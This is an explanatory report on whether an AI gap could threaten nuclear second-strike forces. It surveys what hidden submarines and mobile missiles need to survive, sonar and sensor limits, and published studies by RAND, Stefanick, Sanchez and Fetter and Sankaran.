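# Falling behind in AI and the fear of losing a nuclear second strike

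## What makes a nuclear force survivable, and what is a window of vulnerability?

Second-strike capability is a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Nuclear deterrence depends on it, because a state that expects devastating retaliation has little reason to attack. Since the Cold War, the larger nuclear powers have protected this ability mainly by hiding part of their forces in submarines and on missile trucks that move around on land. Much of the work of finding these submarines and trucks is sorting through sensor data, which artificial intelligence (AI) can do on a larger scale than human analysts can. A state that falls behind in AI, or loses its AI capability to an attack, may therefore fear that in some years a rival will be able to track its submarines and trucks well enough to destroy them. Specialists disagree about whether that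 fear is justified and about what a frightened government would do.

### How nuclear forces survive

Survivability is the likelihood that enough of a nuclear force survives an attack to retaliate. The main threat to it is a counterforce attack, which targets an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A disarming first strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate meaningfully. This is hard to achieve because a single surviving submarine can carry dozens of warheads.

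A missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles and survives by staying hidden. Seawater blocks light and radar within a short distance, so navies have relied mostly on sound to find submarines. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that France, Russia, Britain and the United States adopted missile submarines early, arguing that a surprise attack could hardly reach them. This argument applies only to submarines at sea. Britain has four missile submarines and keeps one on patrol at a time, with about 40 warheads aboard. The others are in port or being overhauled, and an attacker knows where to find them.

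A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries and fires a ballistic missile and survives by moving and hiding. According to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a paper for the American research organization RAND, an attacker that doesn't know the launcher's location at all times must bombard the whole area in which it patrols. Even that is practical only if intelligence has narrowed the area down. Like submarines in port, launchers are vulnerable in their garrisons, where an attacker can destroy them before they disperse.

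Missile silos are shafts whose positions every rival knows, so they rely on reinforcement to survive an attack, and this protects them less as missiles become more accurate. Putting several warheads on one missile makes the problem worse. Russia's 40 oldest heavy missiles can carry up to 400 warheads in total, so an attacker who aimed two warheads at each silo would use 80 to destroy as many as 400. China's new silo fields, by contrast, have about 320 silos and apparently one warhead per missile. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that China has produced only about half of the warheads that these silos will eventually hold. An attacker who could not tell a loaded silo from an empty one would have to aim at all of them.

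Bombers survive by taking off before the attack arrives. On the ground they are easy to damage, as Ukraine showed in 2025 when its drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers. Kristensen and Korda put the Russian fleet at about 67 aircraft before the attacks and about 60 afterwards. Satellite images from that year show Russia spreading its bombers over additional bases.

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles once sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. It lets a state use missiles that would not survive a hit, and it does not depend on hiding them, so it is attractive to a state that has lost confidence in hiding. Kristensen and Korda cite an American assessment that Chinese satellites can detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The danger is firing at a false alarm. In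 1983 the Soviet warning system malfunctioned and falsely indicated an American attack.

### Which states depend on hiding

The table gives Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. These estimates do not separate Russia's mobile missiles from its silo missiles, so that split comes from the table of Russian forces that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) published in May. The figures in brackets are the number of warheads each state has available for those launchers, including many in storage. The table excludes aircraft and Russia's shorter-range missiles.

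| State | Missile submarines | Mobile launchers | Silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 (1,895) | none | 400 (800) |
| Russia | 13 (928) | 198 (558) | 126 (534) |
| China | 6 (72) | about 232 (288) | 343 (221) |
| France | 4 (240) | none | none |
| United Kingdom | 4 (120) | none | none |
| India | 3 (12) | 88 (104) | none |
| Pakistan | none | 126 (126) | none |
| North Korea | none operational | most of the force, total unknown | unclear |
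| Israel | none; 5 diesel submarines may carry cruise missiles (10) | 50 land-based missiles (50), basing secret | unclear |

By this count, submarines and mobile launchers carry about three quarters of Russia's long-range missile warheads and about six in ten of China's missile warheads. The United States relies on hiding its missiles nearly as much as Russia does, but it hides them only on submarines. These states differ in whether they expect to be behind in the technology for finding hidden missiles.

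The number of separate hidden targets matters as well as the share of warheads on them. If an attacker could find and destroy 95 per cent of its targets, a figure chosen only for illustration, Russia would keep about ten of its 198 mobile launchers, with nearly 30 warheads. Britain has one submarine on patrol, so all the warheads on it would survive or be lost together. China has more launchers than Britain but keeps most of its warheads in storage in peacetime. Kristensen and Korda estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that perhaps 34 were on operational forces in January 2026. Such a force needs time to arm and disperse before it can hide, so its survivability depends partly on whether its leaders see a crisis coming.

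The fear is best documented for Russia and China. Geist and Lohn judged in 2018 that both appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their retaliatory forces. The United States was interested in tracking the mobile missiles of minor nuclear powers, and Russia and China worried that the same technology would eventually work against their own. Britain and France are also highly exposed in theory, but they are US allies, so the threat they feared would have to come from another country.

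### From falling behind to acting early

A first strike is preemptive if the attacker believes its opponent is about to strike, and preventive if the attacker sees no imminent attack but expects the balance to be worse later. A government considering preemption has to judge what its opponent is doing this week, and may have satellite images or intercepted orders to help, whereas one considering prevention has to rely on a forecast about weapons and intentions some years off. Writers often blur the distinction. Geist and Lohn, for example, report the view that a state facing the potential loss of its second-strike capability would come under pressure to launch a "preemptive first strike" or to expand its arsenal, although a strike motivated by a loss still years away would be preventive.

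A window of vulnerability is a future period in which a state expects its deterrent to be exposed. The phrase became famous in an American debate about Soviet missiles in the late 1970s and early 1980s. For example, planners in 2027 might conclude that a rival will be able to track most of their mobile launchers by 2033, and that a replacement force that is harder to find will be ready in 2038. The window would run from 2033 to 2038. If a state sees no way of ever restoring its deterrent, the window has no end, which is a worse prospect and probably a stronger motive to act.

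The slow route from an AI gap to a nuclear crisis then has four steps:

1. A nuclear-armed state (the lagging state) falls behind its rival (the leading state) in AI, or loses its AI capability to sabotage or bombing. Its missiles and submarines are as well hidden that day as they were the day before.
2. It expects the leading state's tracking to improve. It cannot see most of the rival's secret programmes, so it extrapolates from whatever it can observe.
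3. It foresees a window of vulnerability and puts rough dates on it.
4. It considers acting before the window opens.

None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Visible trends give the second some support. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) report that the number of satellites placed in orbit rose from about 100 a year in 2000–2010 to more than 2,800 in 2023. A planner in a lagging state might infer that AI analysis of satellite images will make its forces easier to find. But Fetter and Sankaran also argue that, over the next 10 to 20 years, the technologies they examine could make nuclear forces easier to hide and command as well as easier to find. Machine learning, for example, might help an attacker identify launchers but also help a defender deceive the attacker's sensors. A lagging state that expected deception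 to outpace detection would not foresee a window of vulnerability.

The fourth step is the least precise, because "acting" can mean building more launchers, moving to launch on warning, bargaining, sabotage or, at the extreme, a preventive attack. A horizon of a decade or more leaves time for the milder measures, but also for a government to conclude that they will not work and that its position will never again be as good as it is now. Researchers use formal models of preventive war to try to determine when that conclusion makes an attack rational.

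On the fast route, a crisis is already under way and a government fears that it must use its forces within hours or lose them. Geist and Lohn describe one way this could happen, in which a rival moves missiles close to the areas where mobile launchers patrol so that it can strike a launcher within minutes of locating it. (They also call those minutes "windows of vulnerability", but they mean an opening for the attacker, not a period years ahead.) A state that waits may lose its deterrent the same day, and its leaders have little chance to check whether the threat is real. On the slow route, waiting another month does almost no harm, and leaders can use the time to gather intelligence, test countermeasures or talk to the rival. Anyone who argues that the slow route leads to war has to explain why a government would stop waiting.

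### The RAND workshops and the problem of belief

The worry about AI and hidden nuclear forces predates today's AI systems. Much of the later discussion goes back to three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017. Each had 15 to 19 participants from nuclear security, AI research, government and industry, who considered how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Geist and Lohn published the results in 2018. Most of the analysis assumes AI that has advanced a great deal but still makes mistakes.

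The participants disagreed about whether AI could find retaliatory forces. At the second workshop, a group made up largely of nuclear specialists concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, thought states would be able to fool such systems and keep their launchers hidden. Others thought poor data and decoys would defeat even an advanced AI. Geist and Lohn acknowledge that this last view may have been underrepresented, because the engineers who came were probably more interested in AI safety than is typical in their field. The workshops are good evidence of which arguments informed people found plausible in 2017, but weak evidence of what AI will be able to do at sea or on land.

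Geist and Lohn argue that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can actually do. This is the claim of theirs that has lasted best, and it does not depend on the technical forecast. A tracking system can be destabilizing if it merely seems capable, and one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that works. One reason they do not spell out is that a state unsure whether its forces are exposed still has a deterrent to lose and the means to act, while a state whose forces are already fully exposed has few good options left.

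Geist and Lohn's main illustration is a RAND model of attacks on mobile launchers. Even if an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, it can drive away while the weapon is in flight. In the model, with a flight time of ten minutes, covering a single launcher takes three of the larger American submarine warheads or five of the smaller ones. One or two cruise missiles fired from close by could do it. Better recognition software would therefore not disarm Russia or China by itself. Geist and Lohn nevertheless thought that a modest improvement in combining data about missile movements might substantially undermine a state's sense of security, and they pointed to a reaction already under way. Anxiety about its mobile force appeared to have pushed Russia back towards large silo missiles and towards launching during an attack instead of riding it out, before anyone had shown that AI could track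 the mobile launchers.

People often confuse whether the lagging state's deterrent will become exposed with whether its leaders will believe that it will. The physics of sensors, the speed of weapons and the success of countermeasures determine whether it becomes exposed. What leaders believe also depends on what intelligence services report, how much leaders trust them, and what the leading state says and conceals. Leaders could therefore be wrong in either direction. A leading state with a new way of following submarines would have good reason to keep it secret, since disclosure would invite countermeasures, so the lagging state might feel safe when it was not. A leading state without one might still hint that it had it because, as Geist and Lohn observe, a rival who merely fears such a capability may give way in a crisis.

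## How much can AI improve the hunt for missile submarines?

Navies listen for submarines with passive sonar, which uses underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller without alerting its crew. Machine learning is well suited to searching long recordings of a noisy sea. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that Australia, Britain and the United States planned to run AI on data from the sonar buoys that American and Australian patrol aircraft drop into the water. How much this helps depends on why navies miss submarines today. Better software can find recorded sounds that analysts overlook, but it can do much less if a submarine's sound has already faded into the background when it reaches the microphones.

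### The sonar equation

Engineers separate these cases with the passive sonar equation. It adds and subtracts quantities in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 3 dB is a doubling of power and 10 dB a tenfold increase:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

SE is the signal excess, the margin by which a sound clears the level needed for detection. At zero, the sonar detects the submarine about half the time. The other terms are:

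- Source level (SL): how much noise the submarine makes, measured close to the hull.
- Transmission loss (TL): how much the sound weakens on its way to the microphones.
- Noise level (NL): the background from ships, waves and marine life.
- Array gain (AG): what a long row of microphones gains over a single one by listening in one direction and rejecting noise from the others.
- Detection threshold (DT): how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before an operator or a program can report a submarine without raising too many false alarms.

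Machine learning mostly lowers the detection threshold. A neural network trained on recordings may recognise a submarine in a faint signal that older software would miss. It may also add a little array gain by combining the microphones' signals better. It has no effect on the source level, which the shipyard and the captain control, or on the noise and transmission loss, which depend on the sea.

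Real values are secret, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 dB, the noise level is 60 dB, the array gain is 20 dB and the detection threshold is zero. The sonar can detect the submarine with a transmission loss of up to 80 dB. If the sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss is 20 × log₁₀ of the distance in metres, which reaches 80 dB at 10 km. A sensor with a 10 km radius covers about 314 square km, so a patrol area of 10 million square km needs about 32,000 sensors. Covering the area without gaps would take about a fifth more, because the circles would have to overlap.

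If machine learning lowers the threshold by 3 dB, then with spherical spreading the radius grows to about 14 km and the area per sensor doubles, so 16,000 sensors are enough. In shallow water, or in a deep layer that traps sound, the sound spreads mostly sideways and weakens more slowly (cylindrical spreading). If the starting radius is again 10 km, the same 3 dB doubles it, and the number of sensors falls to 8,000. Deploying thousands of sensors in mid-ocean would still be a huge undertaking. Cutting the number a hundredfold, to about 320, would take a gain of 20 dB with spherical spreading or 10 dB with cylindrical. Making the submarine 3 dB quieter would cancel a 3 dB gain from software.

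Software trained to detect submarines in one place and season may do worse in another, because underwater sound conditions vary widely. *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), by Tom Stefanick of the Brookings Institution, collects measurements from waters where Chinese and Russian missile submarines probably patrol. Near the Chinese island of Hainan, the amount of sound lost in transmission can change by 20 to 30 dB with a small change of direction. Noise in the deep central South China Sea varies by as much as 20 dB, a factor of 100, between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, shipping has recently been raising the noise by about 10 dB a decade. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that a changing climate will alter how sound travels underwater, which will affect how well submarines can hide. Stefanick found no comprehensive analysis of how well neural networks cope with such changes.

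False alarms are the other limit. If each of the 32,000 sensors makes one decision a minute, the network makes about 1.9 million decisions an hour. An error rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 190 false contacts an hour, against a handful of real submarines. AI's main promise here is a better classifier, which can reduce this number. But in published tests, neural networks also get worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. Stefanick also cites a theoretical result that the programs that join contacts into tracks can fail, even with unlimited computing power, once false alarms pass a density that depends on the system.

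### Sanchez's study and the forecasts it disputes

*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), published in *International Security*, is the most direct recent test of the worry about AI and submarines. Eli Sanchez, a nuclear engineer by training, did the research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

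The study covers the technologies most often discussed in the debate: quantum sensors, AI, satellites, advanced acoustic sensors and lasers. Sanchez made order-of-magnitude estimates for each one to check whether it comes anywhere near what a search would need. Rough estimates suit the subject because a submarine's exact noise level is secret, and an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters if a sensor falls short by a factor of a thousand. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez's summary for an MIT seminar, explains why most of the candidates fail. Quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection, while satellites and lasers would need technical advances far beyond what seems plausible.

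Only AI applied to passive sonar came out as a real improvement. Sanchez calls the likely gains evolutionary rather than revolutionary, judging by what the relevant algorithms have achieved in unclassified work. Relying on unclassified work is the weakest point of the argument, because a navy with much better software and decades of classified recordings would not publish its results. The sonar equation limits what such a navy could do, but it does not determine how many decibels the best software can recover. The case against lasers in orbit is strong because it rests on a physical limit, which applies to secret programmes too. The finding also concerns submarine forces that are survivable today, so it offers little reassurance to a state whose submarines are noisy.

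Researchers at the Australian National University were much more pessimistic in 2020, judging that countering detection might prove too hard in the 2050s. The two assessments differ partly because Sanchez calculates what known kinds of sensor can do, whereas a forecast for the 2050s has to allow for sensors not yet invented. Sanchez's calculations are the better guide for a government that fears a window of vulnerability in the 2030s. The Australian warning is much harder to test, but it matters more to a government ordering submarines that will still be at sea in the 2050s.

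Other writers expect submarines to become vulnerable sooner. A 2025 Asia Times article suggested that the oceans may become transparent to sensors by the 2030s. City St George's, a university in London, published a similar argument, which describes networked machines that patrol the sea continuously while satellites look for faint ripples and temperature changes on its surface. The argument relies on sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one estimate of a target's location. Several weak, independent clues can add up to strong evidence, so the combined sensors might find a submarine even if each one fails on its own.

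Stefanick accepts that independent sensors improve tracking, but moving their data is difficult. A network can process recordings at each sensor and send only short contact reports, but this discards the faint signals that combining the sensors' data is supposed to recover. Combining the raw data works better but requires far more communication, which is hard to provide underwater. Seabed cables can carry the data, but an opponent can cut them, and buoys that relay it by radio are visible and can be jammed.

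China is attempting something close to the system the pessimists describe. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told a US congressional commission in February 2026 that the "Transparent Ocean" programme is meant to link seabed sensors, relay buoys, ships and aircraft, and satellites (Horowitz 2026, *China's Undersea Strategy*). AI would fuse their data in what Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain". The network is still in research and prototyping. Horowitz thinks AI is unlikely to make the oceans transparent because communicating underwater is difficult, but he expects the network to threaten American attack submarines near China over time. Attack submarines hunt ships and other submarines, including missile submarines, so the network would also help protect China's own deterrent.

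### Why the same technology protects submarines

Stefanick's argument centres on this protective effect. He expects new technology to help the side hiding missile submarines more than the side looking for them for at least the next 20 years, mainly because of geography.

American missile submarines have tens of millions of square km of the Atlantic and Pacific to hide in, and they are probably the quietest in the world. They patrol alone, and a searcher would struggle even to begin looking for them. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and would have to pass American and allied sensors to reach the open ocean. They therefore stay mostly in defended waters near home, called bastions, as Soviet submarines did late in the Cold War. Russia probably uses the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China probably uses parts of the South China, East China and Yellow Seas.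 Each country's bastions cover roughly 3 million square km, which is a much smaller area to search, but the searcher would have to operate among hostile aircraft, ships, mines and sensors.

The defender has several advantages in these waters. It can run cables to the shore, recharge underwater drones nearby and repair whatever breaks. It can use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and detects their echoes, even though this reveals the sonar's position, while an intruding attack submarine must stay silent. It can also record the same stretch of sea for years, which gives its neural networks better training data than an intruder can collect. China and Russia are both installing seabed sensors. Russia's Rubin design bureau is also advertising a drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has a stated range of 1,400 km.

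A long search also favours the defender, because the defender's sensors are looking for the attack submarine while it looks for the missile submarine. If both searches are random, the chance that one succeeds first is its rate of success divided by the sum of both rates. For example, if the defender's sensors are three times as likely as the attack submarine to succeed in any given hour, they succeed first in three cases out of four. Adding sensors improves these odds. A missile submarine that is already being followed can also deliberately lead its pursuer past a field of sensors. American analysts in the Cold War called clearing away a pursuer in this way "delousing".

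Stefanick assumes that sensors and data processing will improve in parallel in the United States and its allies and in China and Russia, which fits poorly with a state that has fallen behind in AI. If only the leading state improves, its attack submarines will hear the lagging state's missile submarines from further away, while the lagging state will get no better at hearing the attack submarines. But much of what protects missile submarines does not need advanced AI, including mines, air defences and the easy decoy Stefanick mentions, a loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine. He thinks AI-generated fake signals would improve such decoys but not transform them. Falling behind would reduce the defender's advantage, but probably not reverse it.

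### Radar, lasers and magnetic sensors

Many of the more alarming forecasts involve ways of finding submarines without sound. These methods all detect real physical effects, but they have trouble with range, clutter or cheap countermeasures.

Satellites can use radar to look for a submarine's wake where it disturbs the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which builds a detailed image from echoes collected as the satellite moves, works at night and through cloud. American and Soviet scientists worked hard on this method from the 1970s on. Chinese simulations and published American results broadly agree that radar can pick out a wake in the right conditions, but that the chance falls sharply if the wind is strong or if the submarine is slow or deep, as missile submarines on patrol choose to be. The defender can also jam the radar or insert false targets into its image, though making them convincing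 requires knowing the satellite's position precisely. Stefanick thinks this kind of radar would be more useful on aircraft over a bastion, where they could look for attack submarines that have to move fast in shallow water.

A satellite could search below the surface with lidar, firing short laser pulses into the sea and looking for light reflected from a hull. Stefanick calculates the energy this would need. A satellite in low orbit covers about 7 km every second, so to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses as it passes over, it must fire about 2,000 pulses a second. At roughly one joule per pulse, which one published model gives as the minimum, the laser needs an output of about 2 kilowatts, less than the roughly 10 kilowatts of the least powerful laser weapons. But clouds block the light, and they cover between half and nearly four fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Decoys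 are also cheap to make, because any object 10 metres across would produce a false contact, and a weak light pointed upwards could swamp the reflection.

Magnetic sensors detect how a steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Quantum versions, which use the behaviour of single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, can be extremely sensitive, and this has led to predictions that they will expose submarines. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an undergraduate thesis at MIT, shows why the gain is smaller than it sounds. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. At best, the detection range is

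d = (μ₀m / 2πB)^(1/3)

where m is the magnetic strength of the submarine, B the weakest field that the sensor can detect and μ₀ a physical constant. A sensor ten times as sensitive therefore reaches only 2.2 times as far. For a large missile submarine and one of the most sensitive sensors in existence, the formula gives about 10 km. The maker of a detector now on sale to navies claims 1.2 km.

Ten km is an upper limit, because the formula leaves out natural magnetic noise. In one airborne test that Coy cites, fluctuations of about 0.01 nanotesla remained even after processing, which gives a range of less than 3 km in the formula. AI might also help here by removing more of the noise, but the signal would still weaken with the cube of distance. Coy cites an estimate that even with a range of 10 km, making the oceans fully transparent would take about a million floating detectors. Navies can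 also demagnetise their hulls more often, fit coils that cancel the submarine's magnetic field, or build with metals that are less magnetic, as the Soviet Union did with some titanium submarines. Chinese researchers have tested a quantum magnetometer carried by a drone, but Horowitz notes that using it to track submarines would require a huge sensor network even in an area like the Taiwan Strait.

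### Following a submarine from port

A navy can avoid searching the ocean for submarines by waiting outside a rival's base and following each one as it leaves. The United States did this in the Cold War. Admiral David Jeremiah, who had commanded its Pacific Fleet, told interviewers that American attack submarines followed the Soviet missile submarines that were at sea. The method requires one expensive attack submarine per target, so cheap uncrewed vessels have revived the idea. *Unmanned Underwater Vehicle (UUV) Systems for Submarine Detection*, a primer from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that mobile sensors combined with smart data processing are making submarines increasingly vulnerable. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether submarines can stay ahead of such vessels indefinitely at an acceptable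 cost.

Stefanick doubts that drones can follow missile submarines. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance, so a follower has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is. This is reliable only if the follower can move faster than the target and still stay quiet. American submarines could follow Soviet ones this way when the Soviet ones were loud. Modern missile submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. A drone is small, so its sonar array is short and sits close to its own noisy motor.

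The drones' limited endurance is the other problem. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power source could travel about 2,800 km at 9 km an hour, but only 560 km at twice that speed. Drones with this range would have to follow a submarine in relays. Nobody knows where the submarine will go, so replacements would have to be waiting throughout its patrol area. If a drone can signal to its replacement over 10 km, a patrol area of 10 million square km needs about 100,000 drones on station, with many more in transit or under repair. A signal that carries 10 km would probably also alert the submarine.

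The figure of 100,000 applies only if one drone cannot last a whole patrol, and newer designs make that less certain. Horowitz gives a range of 18,500 km and a claimed top speed of 37 km an hour for the largest Chinese drones, which are about 40 metres long and were tested at sea in 2025. If such a drone can cover that range at 9 km an hour, it could follow a slow submarine for almost three months without a relay. The largest American drone, the Orca, has a range of 12,000 km. Endurance is therefore a weaker objection than when Stefanick wrote, but noise and the difficulty of tracking by direction alone are still problems. A drone that solved both would need to be as quiet as an attack submarine and perhaps have a reactor like one, and Stefanick expects it to cost nearly as much.

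A drone that follows a submarine openly could use active sonar to measure the distance to it directly. The submarine's crew would then know about the drone, and their navy could confuse it with decoys, send ships to get in its way or, in a war, sink it. Defenders can also sweep the approaches to a port for waiting drones, which is much easier than sweeping an ocean. Open pursuit might still alarm a government in peacetime, when sinking the drone would be a serious step.

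### Finding one submarine and tracking a fleet

Detecting a submarine once is much easier than tracking it for weeks, because each contact quickly goes out of date. If a submarine moves at 10 km an hour and the next sensor passes over six hours later, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,000 square km. To threaten a deterrent, an attacker has to keep track of all the submarines at sea at once.

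Stefanick shows how long it would take merely to find them all. He imagines five missile submarines in a bastion of 3 million square km and ten American attack submarines looking for them. The assumptions favour the hunters: they detect everything within 10 km, raise no false alarms, meet no opposition and know which fifth of the bastion each target is in. Two hunters moving at 10 km an hour could sweep one of those areas in 63 days, which would be enough if the targets stood still. But a moving target can slip into water that the hunters have already searched, so its chance of being found rises more and more slowly:

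P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T)

Here T is 63 days, the time a complete sweep takes. After about 180 days, the chance of having found any given submarine is 95 per cent, and the chance of having found all five is 77 per cent. After 60 days, the chance of having found all five is about 10 per cent. The American patrol areas are at least ten times larger, so a similar search there would take years.

By the same formula, a 3 dB gain from better AI software would shorten the 180 days to about 130 if the sound spread spherically, or to 90 if it spread cylindrically. That would matter in a long war, but it would not let anyone find a fleet within hours at the start of a crisis. The calculation still leaves out the mines, decoys and sensors that the hunters would meet. For this reason Stefanick thinks the most plausible way to threaten a fleet is to follow its submarines continuously from peacetime on. The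 United States had 96 attack submarines in its Atlantic and Pacific fleets in 1985 and 50 in service in 2022, and they would be needed for many other tasks in a war over Taiwan.

Tracking a whole fleet is also harder than tracking a single submarine. Suppose ten submarines are at sea and the hunters know where each one is 90 per cent of the time. If the lapses are independent, the hunters know where all ten are only about 35 per cent of the time. This protects Russia, and increasingly China as it sends more submarines to sea, but not Britain, which has only one on patrol.

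## How much can AI improve the hunt for mobile missiles?

Mobile launchers lack the protection that seawater gives submarines. Light and radar travel freely through air, so satellites and aircraft can look for launchers directly. Even so, the American-led coalition had enormous trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, according to a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center. Sensors have improved a great deal since then, and AI can examine far more of what they collect than human analysts could. But a launcher can still move after the last image of it was taken.

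### From sensor to target

Optical satellites supply most of the images. The French satellites of the late 1980s cost $200 million each to build, and two of them could photograph a given target about once a day. Fetter and Sankaran compare them with the 21 small satellites that the American company Planet operated in 2024, which cost less than $5 million each, show details half a metre across and together pass over a given place six times a day on average. But optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, and places on land have both in only about 30 per cent of hours. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that optical satellites could have photographed all four at once in less than 1 per cent of hours.

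Radar avoids both problems, and satellites can use it in two ways. Synthetic aperture radar makes detailed images of the ground. Moving-target radar picks out vehicles by the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object is approaching or receding. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite moves at about 7 km a second, over 600 times as fast as a truck at 40 km/h. Software has to separate the truck's tiny frequency shift from the much larger one caused by the satellite's motion. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite has nevertheless detected cars moving at only 8 km/h. A launcher can escape moving-target radar by stopping, and the attacker then needs an image of the right spot to find it again.

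Drones can circle over an area for hours, but in peacetime they would violate a rival's airspace, and in a war air defences can shoot them down. Some groups of satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals they receive, so a launcher's crew may reveal its position by radioing headquarters. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, add hidden ground sensors and spying on computer networks. The sensors can monitor a road junction for months or years, and the spying could produce a list of hiding places that is more useful than many satellite images.

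Each of these sensors has gaps that another may fill. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Paul Bracken thinks the improvement will come from repeatedly observing the same target with many kinds of sensor, not from a breakthrough by any single one. The sensors include drone video, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers. AI would have to aim them, find the target in their data and pass its position to a weapon.

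### Where AI removes a bottleneck

The quantity of images is an obstacle. Planet's smallest satellites photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of 4 metres. At that resolution, Russia's 17 million square km fill about a trillion pixels, or more than 500,000 computer screens. If an analyst spent one minute on each screen, checking Russia once a day would take about 1,100 people working eight-hour shifts. A launcher about 20 metres long would be five pixels long in these images. At a resolution of half a metre, it would be 40 pixels long, but checking 64 times as many pixels would take about 70,000 people. With enough computers, software can do this work without fatigue.

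AI can also learn how a missile force behaves. Lieber and Press describe a long peacetime task in which intelligence agencies locate the bases, identify patrol routes, learn the units' routines and map their communications. Suppose a launcher could have reached any of 50 hiding places since the last image, but years of records show that its unit uses only five of them. The number of places to search or bomb then falls tenfold without any new satellites. Fetter and Sankaran report that an American military research programme trains software to find signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile.

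AI helps much less with the physical limits on the search. It can choose which area a satellite should look at next, but it cannot change the satellite's orbit. Hills block a satellite's slanted radar beam from reaching the valleys behind them, and no satellite can see a launcher inside a tunnel. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, accept that machine learning could help an attacker sift data for launchers, but warn that a disarming strike needs the answer in real time, which limits how much the sifting can achieve.

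### How far a launcher can drive between passes

As an illustration, a launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 16 km in the 24 minutes between two satellite passes. If it can go in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square km by the second pass. With a pass every five minutes, it covers 3.3 km and the circle shrinks to about 35 square km. The area is proportional to the square of the time between passes, so passes that are 4.8 times as frequent reduce it by a factor of about 23.

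The launcher also keeps moving while the attacking missile is in flight. Fetter and Sankaran give a flight time of 20 to 40 minutes for long-range missiles fired from land or submarines. The last column of the table assumes a 30-minute flight and an attacker who fires just before the next pass.

| Time between passes | Area when the attacker fires | Area when the warhead arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 800 square km | 4,070 square km |
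| 5 minutes | 35 square km | 1,710 square km |
| None (continuous tracking) | almost none | 1,260 square km |

Passing over every five minutes instead of every 24 therefore shrinks the area the attacker has to destroy by a factor of only 2.4. Even with perfect tracking, the attacker would have to destroy 1,260 square km, unless it could send its missile new information in flight or fire from much closer. Fetter and Sankaran note that the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates because it worries that an opponent could interfere with them.

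Real launchers cannot drive in every direction, which helps the attacker. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attacker needs several to a dozen warheads to be sure of hitting a launcher confined to a single road. If the launcher can choose between roads or leave them, their estimate rises to at least several dozen.

More frequent passes also make it harder for a launcher's crew to move unseen. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the crew can drive between passes and park under cover before the next one. With 24 minutes between passes, hiding places can be up to 16 km apart, but with five minutes they have to be within 3.3 km of each other, so the state needs many more of them. If a constellation watched continuously, the crew could no longer move unseen, at least on open roads.

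### What continuous radar coverage would cost

In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office studied radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Its most capable option, a system of 21 satellites, would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to operate for 20 years. Fetter and Sankaran report that this system could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have watched for fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time. Raising image coverage to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each additional one. Congress cancelled an early military programme of this kind because of its cost.

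Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE had launched 18 of them by the time Fetter and Sankaran wrote, at $5–10 million each, and the best images show details a quarter of a metre across. Launch costs have fallen from about $65,000 per kg on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on a modern heavy rocket. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could provide persistent coverage of the Earth's surface.

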